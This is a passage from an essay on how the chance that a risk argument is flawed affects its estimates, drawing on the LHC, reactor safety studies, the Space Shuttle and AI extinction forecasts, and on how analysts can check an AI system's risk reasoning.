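A possible flaw in the argument matters more when the stated probability is smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. If the argument had only a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the risk would be 10⁻¹². The original 10⁻⁴⁰ would have no noticeable effect on the total.

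A 1% chance of a flaw in the argument makes almost no difference to an estimate of 20%. But the chance of a flaw in the argument behind the hospital estimate could be much higher. If it were 40%, the overall estimate would be 36% if the success rate with an unsound argument were 60%, and 14% if that rate were 5%. A flaw in this argument could therefore change the estimate in either direction, whereas a flaw in an argument for a tiny risk nearly always means that the real risk is higher.

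### How likely is a flaw?

Retraction rates give a rough idea of how often published arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted.

Another way to estimate the chance that an argument is wrong is to count its steps. A 1999 safety analysis for an earlier collider used about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, so one in 10,000 is optimistic even for careful physicists.

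That analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs the probability of disaster given a flaw as well as the probability of the flaw.

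Ord and colleagues suggest assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because the physical theory of his time didn't include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics but left a reaction out of their model, and the explosion was about twice as large as the highest prediction. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a calculation mixed metric and imperial units.

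An analyst could have two reviewers search a sample of an AI system's risk arguments for serious flaws. Suppose the first finds ten flaws and the second finds eight, including four that the first also found. The second reviewer caught 40% of the flaws the first one found, so the second reviewer's eight are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together the reviewers found 14, leaving about six undetected. The true number of undetected flaws is probably higher, because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult ones.

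The chance that an argument is flawed is itself an estimate, and the reasoning behind it may also be flawed. The probability of disaster if the first argument fails is often close to a guess. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, but they argue that rough figures are often enough. In one of their examples, allowing for flaws raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their own reasoning is wrong and readers should take the original figure at face value, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

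They also use the formula in reverse, to find what someone would have to believe for a risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth if the argument were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They think such a low figure needs its own argument. This use of the formula is easier to defend, because people only have to judge whether a limit is believable.

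A second argument can also reduce reliance on the first. In the collider's case, physicists argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, the survival of very dense stars still gave a separate reason to think the danger was limited. As with separately written programs, the second argument adds less protection if both can fail for the same reason, such as a mistaken theory.

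### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its analysts thought this could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. US commercial reactors had then run for a combined total of only about 200 years without a melt, so experience could rule out only risks above about 1.5% per reactor per year. The rest of the support for the estimate came from the analysts' diagrams of how accidents could develop.

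The analysts thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident that would significantly change the total. Lewis and colleagues were less sure, since nobody can prove that a list of possible accidents is complete. They doubted, for instance, that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But they also found assumptions that made the estimate too high, such as giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that the analysts had understated the uncertainty. Others thought the figure was too high. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that it was probably too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four.

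In January 1979, the commission's chairman told Congress that the commission did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. US reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so under the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by that point was only about 2%. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found no conflict with the study, but it compared the accident with the study's estimate for a small release of radioactivity, which is what happened.

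The study's account of how accidents happen held up better than its total. The analysts had identified small coolant leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important causes, and all three played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues had complained before the accident that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect these findings.

By 2012, the world's reactors had run for between 10,000 and 15,000 reactor-years. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, counted three core-damage events, or five if each of the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in 2011 is a separate event.

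Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk differed much more. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts the physicist Richard Feynman's report to the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which Price describes as the level they were aiming for. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in total and lost two shuttles.

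The table compares these estimates with the record, using the higher figure for reactor-years and counting Fukushima once.

| Estimate | Expected events | Actual events | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year | 0.75 | 3 | 4% |
| Core melt, 1 in 4,000 (top of the study's range) | 3.75 | 3 | 72% |
| Shuttle loss, 1 in 100,000 per flight | 0.00135 | 2 | About 1 in a million |
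| Shuttle loss, 1 in 100 per flight | 1.35 | 2 | 39% |

The Shuttle record almost rules out the managers' figure, but it doesn't show that the engineers were right. The chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights is about 24% if the true risk was 1 in 100, and about 25% if it was 1 in 50. The flights were also not repeats of one trial, because NASA redesigned the booster joints that had failed on *Challenger* and lost *Columbia* in 2003 for a different reason. These differences hardly help the managers' estimate, because *Challenger* was lost on only the 25th mission.

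The reactor record is harder to interpret. It suggests a risk four to six times the study's central estimate, near the top of its stated range, but it includes only three events. One of them, Chernobyl, involved a Soviet type of reactor that the study did not cover. Designs also changed after each accident, so some experts argue that there is no fixed basis for statistics. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, reply that insurers' clients also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns. If later reactors were safer, as the 1975 analysts expected, the record would make the original estimate look even more optimistic.

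Fukushima shows why dependence matters. The earthquake cut the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that standard calculations can't account for links between the event that starts an accident and the protections against it, and so tend to understate the risk. Sornette and colleagues add that the usual methods analyse one reactor at a time. According to Wheatley and colleagues, specialists defend the calculations by saying that many were meant to cover only normal operation or faults inside the plant. This is a fair defence of the analysts, but anyone who took the results as the total risk would still have been misled.

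Neither case shows how often risk arguments fail. Both are famous because of their accidents, and few people write about low estimates that nothing has contradicted.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have no adequate argument behind them. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, but nothing in history closely resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics and the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of a large one, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government. A forecaster's success at predicting elections is also little evidence that they can predict extinction.

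Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without such support, the estimates are guesses. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to private or academic forecasts of this kind, but they argue that a government has to justify its restrictions to the people affected and can't do that with a guess.

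They also argue that a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They compare a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough with either score, or about 1,000 if every true probability was below 1%. Even 1,000 is far too many for questions about extinction, so their conclusion still holds.

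One reply is that a government has to act on some view of the risk. As Price argues, people have to work with rough probabilities when they have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If a minister weighs only the cost against the expected losses, the rule is worthwhile when the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects the rule on those grounds is treating the chance as lower than that, even if nobody has written down a number.

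Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented below their essay, that claim also requires confidence about the risk.

They answer that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Price puts it on those who would dismiss a danger, because being wrong would do so much harm. This is mainly a disagreement about political principles, which better forecasting couldn't settle. The reply about implicit numbers shows that refusing to estimate a risk isn't neutral, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe a particular estimate.

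Another reply is that a range may be defensible where a single number isn't. Lewis and colleagues preferred bounds to a single figure for the control rods, provided the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. Suppose better backups are worth buying if the attack on the hospital has more than a 2% chance of success. The hospital should then buy them whether the true figure is 5% or 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

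A comparison between two risk estimates can also be right when both estimates are wrong. If a mistake makes the estimated risks of two designs three times too low, their ranking doesn't change. In the instructions Hendrie sent with the 1979 statement, the commission still allowed its staff to use the study's estimates to compare alternative designs, as long as they took the criticisms into account. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between models on which safety measure works best may matter more than agreement on the expected damage.

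But a missing pathway may affect only one of the options. Suppose a system estimates that attacks on the hospital would succeed 10% of the time if an outside company ran its security, and 15% of the time if the hospital's own staff did. If the system overlooked attacks through the company's account that would raise the first figure to 20%, it would wrongly rank the outside company as safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies less to the hospital question than to extinction, because there have been many ransomware attacks and researchers can run trials. The 2050 question is somewhere in between, because past accidents and attacks provide some evidence about harms of that size but much less about what AI will be able to do by then.

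### What should the system provide?

An analyst can ask the system for the parts of its argument that other people could check. The table gives examples for the hospital question.

| Request | Possible answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | A third of similar hospitals have no offline backups | Survey the hospitals |
| Pathways considered and left out | Included deceptive emails and supplier accounts, left out dishonest staff | Compare the list with past break-ins |
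| Links between steps | Hospitals with weak passwords also install security updates late | Look for the pattern in security audits |
| Evidence that would change the answer | Twenty failed trial attacks would lower 20% to about 10% | Run the trial, then ask again |

Checking the pathways is especially useful, because reviewers easily overlook what an argument leaves out. An analyst could take 50 reports of break-ins that the system hasn't seen and count how many followed a pathway on its list. If only 45 did, about a tenth of similar break-ins probably use pathways that the system missed. The test can't detect a pathway that only future AI would make possible, so the analyst should also ask specialists to list pathways before they see the system's answer.

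The system's explanation has to be short enough for people to follow. Lewis and colleagues called the *Reactor Safety Study* "inscrutable" and found that this made outside review very difficult. The study's summary, which most people read instead, did not sufficiently emphasise the uncertainty. An AI system can easily produce a report as long and as hard to check.

The explanation may also have little to do with how the system reached its number. In the ransom example, the figure that accounted for one panel's low estimates did not appear in its written explanations. An analyst can test for this by changing one premise and asking again in a new conversation. If the explanation lists offline backups as a major factor in the estimate, but the estimate is 20% whether or not the hospital has them, the explanation is wrong.

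Jackson and colleagues recommend recording each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence, and revising the estimate when something undermines an assumption, such as the release of a much more capable AI model. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that it is higher, then having each respond to the other's criticisms. They also recommend testing the argument on smaller, more common events. The reasoning behind the hospital's 20% chance of a successful ransomware attack should also predict how often attackers steal a single employee's password, and the hospital can count those thefts within a few months.
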